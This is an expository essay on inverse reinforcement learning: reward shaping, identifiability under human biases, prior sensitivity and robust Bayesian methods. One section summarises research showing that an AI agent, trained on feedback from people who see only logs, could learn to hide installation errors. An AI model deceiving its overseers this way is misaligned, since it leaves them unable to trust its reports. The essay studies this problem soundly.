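### Reward shaping

Suppose we drop the reference points but know everything else: the person's beliefs are correct, we know her discount factor γ, and she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, allowing for her own later noise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that many different reward functions still produce the same policy. The proof begins by choosing any number Φ(s) for each state s.

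1. Add Φ(s) to the value of every action available in state s. The Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between action values, so the person's choices stay the same.
2. The value of being in state s also rises by Φ(s).
3. Find the reward that would give these new action values. An action's value is its reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, so the new reward must be

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) × Φ(s′)

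This change of reward is called potential-based shaping. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving the converse in 2002, that under these conditions any two rewards that produce the same policy differ by shaping.

One reward function in this family takes no inference at all. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the choice probability, log π(a|s), always works as a reward and fits any behaviour perfectly. It is a close relative of the explanation in which the person wants exactly what she does. In the running example, where the formula multiplies differences in value by 0.5, we have to divide the logarithms by 0.5. Someone who chooses S with probability 0.679 then values S more than L by

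(log 0.679 − log 0.321) / 0.5 ≈ 1.5

which is the same difference as in reward B. The recipe gives this answer for all three people who choose alike, including the two who value L at 10.

Shaping is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour leaves only one other ambiguity, which is that reward can be moved between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, so it doesn't matter which one an algorithm finds.

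This stops being true when the environment changes. Suppose a Boltzmann chooser with reward A and no discounting values S at 4 and L at 10, and choosing L starts a three-step wait. If we shape the reward by giving the first step of the wait a potential of 8, choosing L gives an immediate reward of −8, completing the first step gives 8, and the arrival of L still gives 10. The total is still 10, so the person behaves the same way.

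Suppose the first step is then no longer needed, so L arrives sooner. Under the original reward, L is still worth 10, more than S. Under the shaped reward, choosing L still subtracts 8, but the 8 is never added back, so L is worth only 2, less than S. An assistant that had learned the shaped reward would wrongly give her S.

The change in the environment can be tiny. If the first step drops out only one time in a thousand, a potential of 8,000 has the same effect. Skalse and Abate can therefore prove that if the transition probabilities differ at all, some rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. They prove the same for any change in the discount factor, provided the person's actions affect what happens next.

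These are worst cases. A prior that made very large rewards unlikely would exclude potentials of 8,000, though perhaps not potentials of 8. But an inferred reward is meant to be used in new situations, where the guarantee fails.

### When the observer knows the bias

The person in the shaping examples so far has had no systematic bias, and the ambiguity about her reward has been harmless in an unchanged environment. If she does have a bias, the ambiguity can be harmful even in an unchanged environment, and even when the observer knows exactly what the bias is. Skalse and Abate prove this in their paper on non-exponential discounting.

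The gym example shows why. Consider a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, and compare her original rewards with a different set:

| | Buy membership | Exercise | Enjoy the benefits | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Alternative rewards | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With the original rewards, buying a membership seems worth 1 to her at the start, and exercising seems worth −1 once she has bought it. With the alternative rewards, she simply likes having a membership and dislikes exercise. These two values are unchanged, so she behaves the same way.

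But how to help her depends on which set of rewards she has. Without discounting, the best plan under the original rewards is to buy a membership and exercise, for a total of 13. Under the alternative rewards, the best plan is to buy a membership and go home, for a total of 1, because exercising would reduce the total to 0. An observer who knows that she is naive, and knows her discount curve and noise level, still can't tell whether encouraging her to exercise would help her.

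Skalse and Abate's general result covers people who behave in a naive, sophisticated or resolute way, with Boltzmann noise, in tasks that always end within a limited number of steps and where actions can affect which states come next. If any constant discount factor is used to judge what is best for the person, then for every true reward, another reward produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under that factor. The only exception is a factor equal to the person's own discount on the first step, which is one half when k = 1. Even with that factor, some environments leave the optimal policy ambiguous if the person doesn't discount exponentially over the whole task.

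They also describe the ambiguity exactly for naive and sophisticated planners. It is again a kind of shaping, which adds the same number to every action value in a state, but the action values are now the biased planner's. The new reward has no simple formula, so one has to work it out backwards from the end of the task.

The problem arises because the person discounts future rewards differently from the way we do when we judge what is good for her. A change in reward that cancels out under her discounting may not cancel out under ours. The same problem arises for people who discount at a constant rate if we judge their welfare at a different rate. Correcting for a bias always involves such a difference, because the purpose is to find out what the person would do without the bias.

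The theorem shows that such an alternative reward exists, but not that it is plausible. Based on their prior, someone who knows gyms would probably find it easier to believe that people buy memberships to get fit than that they buy them because they like owning them.

### When people can't see what they are judging

In the running example, an observer who knew the person's false belief could recover what she wants. If the observer knows that she thinks L arrives one time in four, and her choices show that she treats the chance of L as worth 2.5, then she must value L itself at 10.

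But in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that knowing people's beliefs isn't always enough to infer the reward. They study people who train an AI system by comparing examples of its work but see only part of what it did. Each person forms a belief about what happened in each example and compares the expected total rewards, with Boltzmann noise.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software, and the person sees only a log. The agent can run the installation in a way that hides error messages, but a successful installation produces the same log either way. Suppose that when the person sees this log, she thinks both methods are equally likely, and her choices show that she values the outcome at 5 on average. She may value both kinds of success at 5. But she may also value an ordinary success at 0 and one with hidden errors at 10, or at −90 and 100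 respectively. Her choices would be the same in every case, so an agent trained on them could learn to hide errors even if it had a perfect model of her beliefs.

A change to the values of the outcomes does not show in a person's behaviour if some reward function could produce it and, whatever she sees, it averages to zero under her beliefs. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. Unlike shaping in a fixed environment, these changes can alter which policy is best.

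In another example, in which the agent could produce longer or shorter logs, the comparisons left no ambiguity and determined the values up to a constant. Lang and colleagues ran four tests with a simulated person. A learner that knew her beliefs found the best policy in three of them, while the standard method, which assumes that she sees everything, found it in none. They attribute the one failure to ambiguity. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, which they attribute to luck.

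Nobody knows another person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. In the running example, an observer who assumed the person believed the chance was 0.2, when they actually believed it was 0.25, would infer that L is worth 12.5 instead of 10. But if the observer has no idea what the person believes the chance is, L could be worth anything from 2.5 upwards. Beliefs also differ between people, and in a complex environment nobody has a belief about every detail. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

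*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that the ambiguity depends only on the model of the person's beliefs, not on her values or choices. A designer could therefore at least check for the problem before collecting any feedback, by testing whether the belief model is "complete". A model is complete if every difference that her feedback can't reveal also has no effect on the values of the outcomes.

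### What a finite library changes

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems do not apply to a library of a few bias models, because the library gives every planner outside it a probability of zero. None of the five models in the running example describes someone who seeks what she values least, so the exact opposite of her reward can no longer explain her behaviour. Excluding the other planners is a strong assumption, and the behaviour does not support it, since those planners fit just as well. It is still weaker than assuming noisy rationality alone.

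The library still includes some models that resemble the absurd planners. The two-step planner is a sensible model of a short-sighted person, but that person ignores L, so her choices reveal no more about rewards A and B than the choices of someone following a fixed policy.

How much the observer can learn depends on the behaviour. With rewards A and B and the five models, there are ten combinations, which predict only four different rates of choosing S:

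| Chance of S | Combinations that fit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Boltzmann or risk-sensitive with A | A |
| 0.68 | Boltzmann or risk-sensitive with B, hyperbolic or false belief with A | A or B |
| 0.84 | Hyperbolic or false belief with B | B |
| 0.88 | Two-step planner with A or B | A or B |

If the person nearly always chooses L, the observer can be confident that she values it more than S, because every bias in this library either works against L or has no effect. If she usually chooses S, the observer may never learn which she values more. Choices of L would also be harder to interpret if the library included an optimist, who overestimates how valuable or certain L is.

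A designer can draw up a table like this for any finite library by computing the policy for each combination of reward and bias, then grouping the combinations that produce the same policy. If every group contains only one reward, up to harmless shaping, then enough data will identify the reward, provided that the right combination is in the library. If a group contains several rewards, the designer knows before seeing any behaviour that the observer could confuse them.

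Explanations that predict nearly the same behaviour are also hard to separate. With choice rates of 0.84 and 0.88, it takes about 500 choices for the evidence to reach twenty to one on average. Changing the hyperbolic model's k from 1 to 0.9 would break the tie between the hyperbolic discounter with reward A and the Boltzmann chooser with reward B, since the discounter would then choose S with probability 0.66 instead of 0.68. But if the Boltzmann explanation were true, it would take about 2,600 choices to favour it by twenty to one. Few people make the same choice that many times, so in practice the conclusion would still depend mostly on the prior.

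## How far the answer depends on the prior

For a given library and record of choices, we can calculate exactly how much the conclusion depends on the prior. To compare two combinations of reward and bias model, Bayes' rule multiplies their prior odds by how much better one predicts the choices than the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the choices under one ÷ probability under the other)

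For observationally equivalent combinations, the ratio in brackets is always one, so their posterior odds always equal their prior odds.

When two combinations of reward and bias predict different behaviour, the prior odds between them soon change as choices are observed. For example, if someone chooses S with probability 0.68, an observer might start out believing that a hyperbolic discounter with reward B, who would choose S with probability 0.84, is a thousand times likelier than the correct explanation. Each choice raises the odds of the correct explanation by about 9% on average, so the observer considers the two equally likely after about 83 choices.

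### More data, more disagreement

Three observers use the library that contains only Boltzmann rationality and hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. They all give rewards A and B a prior probability of one half each. They differ only in the prior probability they give to hyperbolic discounting, which is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The table shows how probable each observer thinks reward A is.

| Choices seen | Prior on hyperbolic 0.2 | Prior on hyperbolic 0.5 | Prior on hyperbolic 0.8 |
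|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, of S | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 10, with 7 of S | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 100, with 68 of S | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The observers start in complete agreement about the reward, and the evidence drives them apart. After 100 choices, only two combinations still have a noticeable probability, hyperbolic discounting with reward A and Boltzmann rationality with reward B. If h is the prior probability of hyperbolic discounting, the probability of reward A is then

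P(A | 68 of 100) ≈ h / (1 + h/4000)

which is h to three decimal places. What each observer concludes about the reward is just what they assumed about the bias.

An observer would find this hard to notice from her own update alone. The observer who moves from 0.50 to 0.80 seems to have learned that the person values L more, and the one who moves from 0.50 to 0.20 seems to have learned the opposite. The third observer ends up at 0.50 again and seems to have learned nothing, although the choices ruled out two of the four combinations. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, point out that in economic models, too, a change from prior to posterior doesn't show that the data determine a quantity. A better test is to change the prior and see whether the posterior changes too.

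### The choice of library is part of the prior

A designer with no idea which biases are common might give every model in the library the same weight. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* traces this to Keynes's principle of indifference, and *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) considers it reasonable when there is little prior information. But equal weights mean something different for every list of models. Here is the probability of reward A after the same 100 choices, as the library grows:

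| Library, with equal weights | Models that fit with A | Models that fit with B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, hyperbolic | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The same plus false belief | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The same plus risk-sensitive | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| The same plus two-step planner | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

Adding the false-belief model raises the probability of reward A to two-thirds, and adding the risk-sensitive model brings it back to one half, even though the person's behaviour is the same throughout. The two-step planner makes no difference because the person's choices are over a million times less likely under it than under the other explanations.

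Statisticians call this problem dilution. When a list contains several near-copies of one model, equal weights give that model's predictions too much probability and everything else too little. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) describes a simple remedy: sort the models into clusters, give each cluster the same total weight, and divide that weight equally within the cluster.

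The designer still has to choose the clusters. In the library of four models, one cluster could hold the two that take L at its full worth and the other the two that undervalue it. Reward A then has probability 1/2. It seems just as natural to put noisy rationality in one cluster and the three biases in the other. Reward A then has probability 1/3, because noisy rationality, with half the weight, and the risk-sensitive model, with a sixth, both support reward B. Which models are near-copies also depends on the situations observed, since hyperbolic discounting and the false belief would no longer match if S were delayed too.

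Economists have had this problem with models of economic growth, where the list of possible causes is long and many of them overlap. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019), a survey, describes researchers who gave equal weight to each theory of growth instead of to each model. It also describes a comparison of three priors over growth models, one uniform and two designed to handle related models. Predictions were about equally good under all three, but the conclusions about which causes mattered differed widely. Predictive accuracy therefore didn't show which prior to trust, and it never can when the choice is between observationally equivalent pairs of rewards and biases.

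The problem remains even with a short list of models. Steel cites a study of whether the death penalty deters murder. It included only 20 models, each a defensible way to set up the analysis, and their estimates ranged from about 21 lives saved per execution to about 64 lives lost.

A longer list has its own drawback. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) points out that each added model takes some probability away from the right one, so researchers must either leave out models that could matter or accept overly cautious results. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) recommends replacing a long list of weak models with one continuous model that contains them all. In a library of biases, some of the separate types would become adjustable parameters, which also need priors.

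### How wide a range to allow

So far, k has been fixed at 1. Suppose instead that the designer knows only that k lies somewhere in a range, and treats every value in the range as equally likely. With equal weights on the two types and on the two rewards, the same 100 choices now give:

| Prior for k | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0.50 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 2 | 0.23 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 20 | 0.03 |

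A hyperbolic discounter with reward A fits the record well only if k is between roughly 0.7 and 1.7, so a wider prior range for k penalizes this model more for its flexibility. A designer who tried to keep an open mind by choosing a range of 0 to 20 would end up almost certain that the person values S more.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) warn in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that a model's posterior probability can be sensitive to the prior on a parameter even when the parameter's estimate is not. Suppose a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, and its prior is a bell curve with a spread of 10. Increasing the spread to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the estimate, because the prior is already almost flat over the values that matter, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. Steel adds that this sensitivity doesn't fade as the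 data grow, and that a wide enough prior can give the simplest model the highest posterior probability whatever the data are.

*Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions* (2012) proposes giving more weight to models with wider priors, which would cancel the effect. In the example, a designer who makes the range of k ten times wider would also raise the prior odds of hyperbolic discounting to ten to one. The probability of reward A would then be 0.24, close to its value for the narrower range, instead of 0.03. But those odds amount to a 91% prior probability that the person discounts hyperbolically. The designer would have chosen that figure to offset the wider range, and it may not match anyone's beliefs about people.

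In the study of the three lunches, the 0.59 probability that the walker prefers the cafe also depends partly on the prior for the noise level, which is how carelessly the walker may act. The probability rose when Evans and colleagues made high noise less likely in advance, because noise is the main alternative to temptation as an explanation for the long detour.

### The reward prior, and whether it is independent of the bias

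After the 100 choices, with k fixed at 1 again, the odds between the two rewards come down to a single comparison:

P(A | choices) ÷ P(B | choices) ≈ P(A and hyperbolic) ÷ P(B and Boltzmann)

The right-hand side contains only prior probabilities. If reward and bias are independent, each joint probability is the product of a reward prior and a bias prior, so the two priors count equally. An observer who gives hyperbolic discounting a probability of 0.2 but reward A a probability of 0.8 ends up at even odds.

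The reward prior can also affect the observer's conclusion about the bias. Suppose L is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 20. A Boltzmann chooser would perceive its worth accurately, while a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 would perceive it as worth anything from 0 to 5. The recorded choices suggest a perceived worth of about 2.5. The hyperbolic model spreads its probability over a range a quarter as wide, so it gives four times as much probability to values near 2.5, and the choices favour it by four to one. If L could be worth at most 8, the choices would instead favour the Boltzmann model by almost two to one. The limit on L therefore determines which model is favoured, even though the observer seems to have learned about the bias from behaviour.

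This doesn't contradict the rule about prior odds, because that rule applies to single combinations of reward and bias, and a whole bias model contains many. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2022), in *Uncertain identification*, proved that the rule extends to whole models only when the models can produce exactly the same range of behaviour and share the same prior over that behaviour. No data will then change the models' probabilities, though data can change them if the models have different priors over behaviour.

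Assuming that rewards and biases are independent can also affect the answer. People who value later rewards highly may be the ones who have learned to wait for them, or the ones who struggle most to wait. In a footnote, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella distinguish knowing that two things are unrelated from not knowing how they are related. Designers often choose an independent prior because they don't know the relationship, but such a prior represents knowing that there is none.

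To see what difference this makes, keep the prior probability of reward A at 0.5 and allow any relationship between reward and bias:

| Prior on hyperbolic | Probability of A if independent | Range if any relationship is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.71 to nearly 1 |

The observers still disagree, but each is now also unsure of their own answer. With a prior of 0.5 on hyperbolic discounting, the effect happens to cancel out, and the answer stays at 0.5 unless the relationship is extremely strong.

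### What the statistics of partial identification adds

A quantity is partly identified if unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of values but not to a single value. If k can be anything from 0 to 2, someone who chooses S 68% of the time could value L at anything from 2.5 to 17.5. Observing more choices would let us estimate the ends of this range more precisely, but it wouldn't make the range narrower.

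Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, showed that Bayesian inference can always give an answer in such cases, provided that the prior is a proper probability distribution. But he warned that there is no "Bayesian free lunch", because the data will leave the probabilities of some quantities exactly as they were. If the library contained only two-step planners, for example, the value of L would be one of these quantities.

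The answer can also be much too precise. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, proved that in large samples, the interval of most probable values leaves out part of the set that the data allow. The running example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose L is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 20, k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and the two are independent. We then watch the person for so long that we know she perceives L as worth exactly 2.5. Her choices are compatible with every value of L from 2.5 to 17.5, but the posterior isn't flat over that range. It rises in proportion to L:

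- The 90% most probable values run from 6.0 to 17.5.
- The probability that she values L more than S is 0.97.

Neither prior appears to favour L, and her choices are equally consistent with a value of 3 and a value of 15. The slope arises because steeper discounting maps a wider range of true values to each small range of perceived values, so more of the prior probability falls on steep discounting, where L is worth a lot.

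Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, propose a way around this. They split the prior into a part that data can revise and a part that data can't. Here, the revisable part is the prior over how much L seems to be worth to the person, and the unrevisable part is the prior over how that perceived worth divides into true worth and discounting. They keep a single prior for the revisable part, allow every possible prior for the unrevisable part, and report the lowest and highest resulting posterior probabilities.

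The table shows the results of applying their method to three people who each make 100 choices. Here k can be anything from 0 to 2, and L has no upper limit.

| Choices of S | Perceived worth of L, about | True worth of L, about | Lowest probability that L beats S | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 17.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 4.4 | 4.4 to 30.8 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 to 58.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

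For the person who chose S 68 times, the method doesn't determine whether she values L more, which is reasonable because her choices don't settle the question. For the person who chose S 45 times, the probability that he values L more is at least 0.84, however much he discounts. The remaining doubt comes from ordinary sampling error, which more choices would reduce. The person who chose S 10 times is practically certain to value L more, because discounting can only make L look worse.

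Allowing every prior can be too cautious, since few people would take seriously a prior that puts everyone at k = 2. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella therefore combine the two approaches. They use a single prior for models where they trust one and every prior for the rest, then average the results using the model weights. Suppose the designer gives noisy rationality a weight of w, and gives the rest to hyperbolic discounting with any prior over k from 0 to 2. If both models share the same prior over perceived worth, the weights stay fixed, and the average value of L for the person who chose S 68 times is somewhere between

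2.5 and 2.5w + 17.5(1 − w)

The upper end falls below 4, the value of S, only if w is more than 0.9. A designer can therefore conclude that L is worth less than S on average, whatever the prior over k, only if they are more than 90% sure in advance that the person has no bias.

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella ran the same kind of calculation on a standard model of monetary policy. Economists often conclude from such models that output falls when a central bank tightens policy. They found that this conclusion requires a prior probability above 0.28 for the assumption that prices don't respond immediately. A reader who finds the assumption less plausible than that shouldn't accept the conclusion. Readers can use a threshold like this without agreeing on a prior.

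### Varying the prior and reporting the range

A designer can apply these ideas to any finite library:

1. Calculate the probability of the observed choices under every combination of reward, bias model and parameters, and store the results.
2. Decide on a set of priors that reasonable people might hold, before looking at the conclusions.
3. Find the lowest and highest posterior probabilities of the conclusion over that set.
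4. Find the prior weight at which the conclusion would change.
5. Repeat the process with other defensible libraries and parameter ranges.

Only the first step involves planning problems. A new prior reweights the stored results, so trying thousands of priors takes very little compute. If the set of priors is defined by upper and lower limits on each model's weight, only its corners need checking, because the highest and lowest probabilities always occur there.

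Suppose that each of the five models in the library can have any weight from 0.1 to 0.4, as long as the weights add up to one, and that the two rewards are equally likely. For the person who chose S 68 times in 100, the probability of reward A ranges from 0.22 to 0.78, depending on the weights. For someone who chose S five times in 100, it is above 0.999 whatever the weights. Equal weights alone would give 0.50 and nearly 1, and a reader couldn't tell from those two numbers that the 0.50 depends almost entirely on the weights.

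The review by Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read describes several other ways to state a set of priors. One is to fix the prior for each unknown and leave the relationship between the unknowns open, as in the table on independence. Another, called contamination, starts from a preferred prior and replaces a small share of it with any other prior. With the two-model library and equal weights, replacing a tenth of the prior gives a range of 0.41 to 0.59 for reward A, and replacing a fifth gives 0.33 to 0.67.

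An analyst can also allow only priors within a certain distance of a preferred one. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) developed this approach in *Estimation under Ambiguity* because they thought that both a single prior and complete ignorance often misrepresent what a researcher knows.

Someone still has to choose the set of priors, and a designer who wanted a firm conclusion could choose a narrow set. But a stated set is easier to criticise than a single prior, because a critic can name a reasonable prior that it leaves out and recalculate with that prior included. How widely the answers vary across the set also matters for how a system should act, because if one action is best under every prior, the system can take it without settling which prior is right.

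### Where a prior could come from

A better-justified prior would shrink the range. The obvious source is research on how common and how strong each bias is, such as the survey of time preferences in 61 countries or the meta-analysis of loss aversion. In economics, two researchers based a prior for a model of supply and demand on a meta-analysis of earlier work. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella note that the earlier work supplied averages and spreads, but that the researchers chose the rest of the distribution for convenience, and that relationships between the unknowns were especially hard to determine.

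A deeper objection is that these studies have to assume a reward in order to measure a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the reverse problem, that the probability of a person's behaviour given her reward isn't defined until someone specifies a prior over planners. In the 61-country survey, someone who is short of rent this month but expects to be comfortable by next year could make the choices that counted as present bias without being biased. If many participants were like this, a prior based on the survey would overstate present bias, and a system that used the prior would treat real needs as mistakes.

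The objection shows that such a prior still relies on assumptions about what people want, but those assumptions may be safer in the study than in the application. Almost everyone would rather have $550 than $500 on the same day, but nobody can say in advance how much a stranger likes donuts. Researchers can also ask about participants' finances, or assign rewards in a game. Someone who is patient about a bank transfer may not be patient in front of a donut shop, so generalizing from money to everything else is probably less reliable.

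The prior could also come from theory. If people's biases are efficient ways to use a limited brain, one could work out which errors to expect by considering how much effort thinking takes and the environments in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it would wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. For example, contraception would count as a planning error.

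Some statisticians judge a prior partly by whether its results look reasonable, a practice that Steel discusses with some sympathy. In forecasting, the data provide a separate check, but data can't distinguish between observationally equivalent pairs. A designer who adjusts the prior until the inferred rewards look sensible is therefore adding their own view of what people ought to want. Even if they are right, the result isn't a finding about the person. Preferring simple models doesn't solve this problem either, since simplicity can't separate a reward from its opposite.

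Another option is empirical Bayes, which sets the prior weights to the values that make the observed choices most probable. It works badly here. Raising the prior on hyperbolic discounting from 0 to 1 makes the 100 choices only about 0.03% more probable, but the method would still set it to 1 and infer reward A with near certainty.

Data from many people are more useful. A hierarchical model treats each person's reward and bias as draws from a population and estimates that population's make-up at the same time. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* describes random-effects model selection, which does this for types of model, so different people can follow different models. The estimated share of people following each model then serves as the bias prior for the next person.

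How much this helps depends on how varied the population is. If everyone chose S 68% of the time, any mixture of the equivalent explanations would fit, and a million people would tell us no more than one. But suppose we watch a varied population, using the two-model library, and find that:

- 40% of people choose S about 5% of the time, so they must be Boltzmann choosers with reward A
- 10% choose it about 84% of the time, so they must be hyperbolic discounters with reward B
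- 50% choose it about 68% of the time, and could be either hyperbolic discounters with reward A or Boltzmann choosers with reward B.

If reward and bias are independent across the population, exactly two mixtures fit these figures. Either 80% of people have reward A and 50% discount hyperbolically, or 50% have reward A and 20% discount hyperbolically. Among the people who choose S 68% of the time, 80% have reward A under the first mixture and 20% under the second. To choose between the mixtures, an outside estimate of how common hyperbolic discounting is would only need to be accurate enough to distinguish 50% from 20%. Without independence, the share of that group with reward A could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

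## Which further evidence separates reward from bias

Knowing how common a bias is helps to infer what the average person wants, but a system that serves one person needs to know what that person wants. When several explanations predict her choices equally well, the system has to find a situation in which they predict different choices. Each such test also relies on something else, such as the reward or the amount of noise, staying the same.

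### Changing the delay

Suppose S and L both arrive ten steps later than before. The Boltzmann chooser with reward B doesn't discount, so she still chooses S with probability 0.68. For the hyperbolic discounter with reward A, that probability falls to 0.46. After about 30 such choices, the evidence would favour the right explanation by twenty to one on average.

The person who believes that L arrives only one time in four still has a 0.68 chance of choosing S, because the delay doesn't affect her belief. Her choices reveal this belief only if someone proves to her that L always arrives. She then values L at 10, and her chance of choosing S drops to 0.05.

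| Situation | Boltzmann, reward B | Hyperbolic, reward A | False belief, reward A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Both options ten steps later | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Proof that L arrives | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| L arrives immediately | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

The delay test needs as many as 30 choices because a long delay makes both options seem nearly worthless to the hyperbolic discounter, so noise determines most of her choices. If L can be made to arrive immediately, two or three choices are enough.

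The delay test distinguishes poorly between kinds of discounting. Someone with reward A and a constant discount factor of 0.63 also chooses S with probability 0.68 at first, and 0.50 after the extra delay. It would take about 700 choices to distinguish her from the hyperbolic discounter. But both value L more than S, so an observer who only wants to know the reward doesn't need to distinguish them.

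The test assumes that the person chooses with the same care at both delays. If the Boltzmann chooser paid less attention to distant options, so that the factor of 0.5 in her choice rule fell to 0.1, her chance of choosing S would fall to 0.54 even if she didn't discount. But inattention can't lower that chance below one half, so a clear majority of choices for L would still be good evidence of discounting.

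Using the proof also requires assuming that she believes it. Suppose the false belief and the Boltzmann explanation start out equally likely, and one in five people with the false belief would ignore the proof. If she keeps choosing S 68% of the time, the probability of reward A falls only to 0.17, no matter how long the observer watches.

Economists have a similar problem when they try to measure present bias from everyday choices. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove that suitable data can narrow the two numbers in the quasi-hyperbolic curve, the constant factor and the extra discount, to a finite set of pairs. In their simulations, however, they could estimate the product of the two precisely but each one only poorly.

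For example, suppose one person has a constant factor of 0.9 and an extra discount of 0.5, while another has a constant factor of 0.45 and no extra discount. Both weight tomorrow at 0.45 of today, so both prefer one apple today to two tomorrow. If the choice is between one apple in a year and two apples in a year and a day, the extra discount applies to both options and cancels out, so the first person prefers two apples while the second still prefers one. Abbring and colleagues recommend basing the measurement on preference reversals like the first person's, which they illustrate with an example from the economist Richard Thaler.

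They also suggest looking for people who restrict their own later choices and get nothing else in return, as Beth does when she detours around the donut shop. But only people who foresee their temptation would do this, and Abbring and colleagues' identification results assume such foresight.

### Watching the same person in another environment

A second environment can also remove the ambiguity from reward shaping, where attaching a number to each state changes the reward but not the behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two sufficiently different environments are enough to remove it for a Boltzmann-rational person.

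Their argument is that a wrong reward would have to fit the behaviour in both environments. Write w₁ and w₂ for the numbers attached to the states in each environment, P₁ and P₂ for the transition probabilities, and γ₁ and γ₂ for the discount factors. A wrong reward can fit both only if

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ P₁(s′|s,a) × w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ P₂(s′|s,a) × w₂(s′)

for every state s and action a. If this equation holds only when w₁ or w₂ is the same in every state, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simpler reading, that identification fails when shaping in one environment can produce the same reward as shaping in the other. With ten states and three actions there are 30 equations for 20 unknowns, so this shouldn't happen often.

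In the earlier shaping example, the true and shaped rewards fitted the same behaviour in the first environment. The second environment removes the first step of the wait for L. There, the true reward predicts that the person will choose S with probability 0.05 and the shaped reward predicts 0.73, so a few choices rule out the shaped reward.

If the two environments are nearly the same, the theorem may still apply but have little practical use. If the first step drops out only one time in a thousand, for example, the two rewards predict almost identical behaviour, and it would take about eight million choices to favour the right one by twenty to one. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of how stable the equations are when the observer has to estimate the policies.

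A person's behaviour in a single environment can be enough to infer her reward if there is a deadline. As it approaches, she has less future to consider, so her choices at different times are a little like choices in different environments. Cao and colleagues prove that her changing policy determines the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows what she gets at the end, and her actions lead to varied enough paths through the states.

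These results all assume Boltzmann choice with a known noise level and discount factor, so they take the bias model as given. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer who allows every possible bias model still can't determine the reward, but with a small library of models, a new environment can help a great deal.

In the gym example, the naive discounter might want the benefits of exercise or just like having a membership. If the benefits arrived at the same moment as the exercise, she would exercise after buying the membership with probability 0.999 in the first case and 0.38 in the second.

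### Comparing people who want the same thing

Observing different people can provide the same kind of evidence as observing one person in different environments, if the people share a reward function. Suppose long observation shows that one person perceives L as worth 2.5 and another perceives it as worth 4.4. If they have the same reward function and their only possible bias is discounting, L must be worth at least 4.4 to each of them. The first person therefore values L more than S, which we could never have learned from her choices alone. This conclusion could be wrong if the two people have different tastes.

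*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies this idea for people with different constant discount factors. One example is intensive care, where doctors with the same goal may differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. Cao and colleagues' theorem covers two such people if the observer knows both discount factors. Yao and colleagues study the case where the observer has to infer them.

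They show that guessing the discount factors is risky. For a given guess, there may be no reward that explains everyone's behaviour, which at least reveals the mistake. But there may also be exactly one, which may be wrong. Their test for telling these cases apart compares the ranks of two matrices, one guess at a time.

Observing more people makes a wrong guess easier to detect. With K people, |A| actions and |S| states, the observer has K × |A| × |S| equations but only (K + 1) × |S| unknowns, so each extra person adds more equations than unknowns. In three small simulated tasks with three people each, Yao and colleagues tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination had a reward that fitted.

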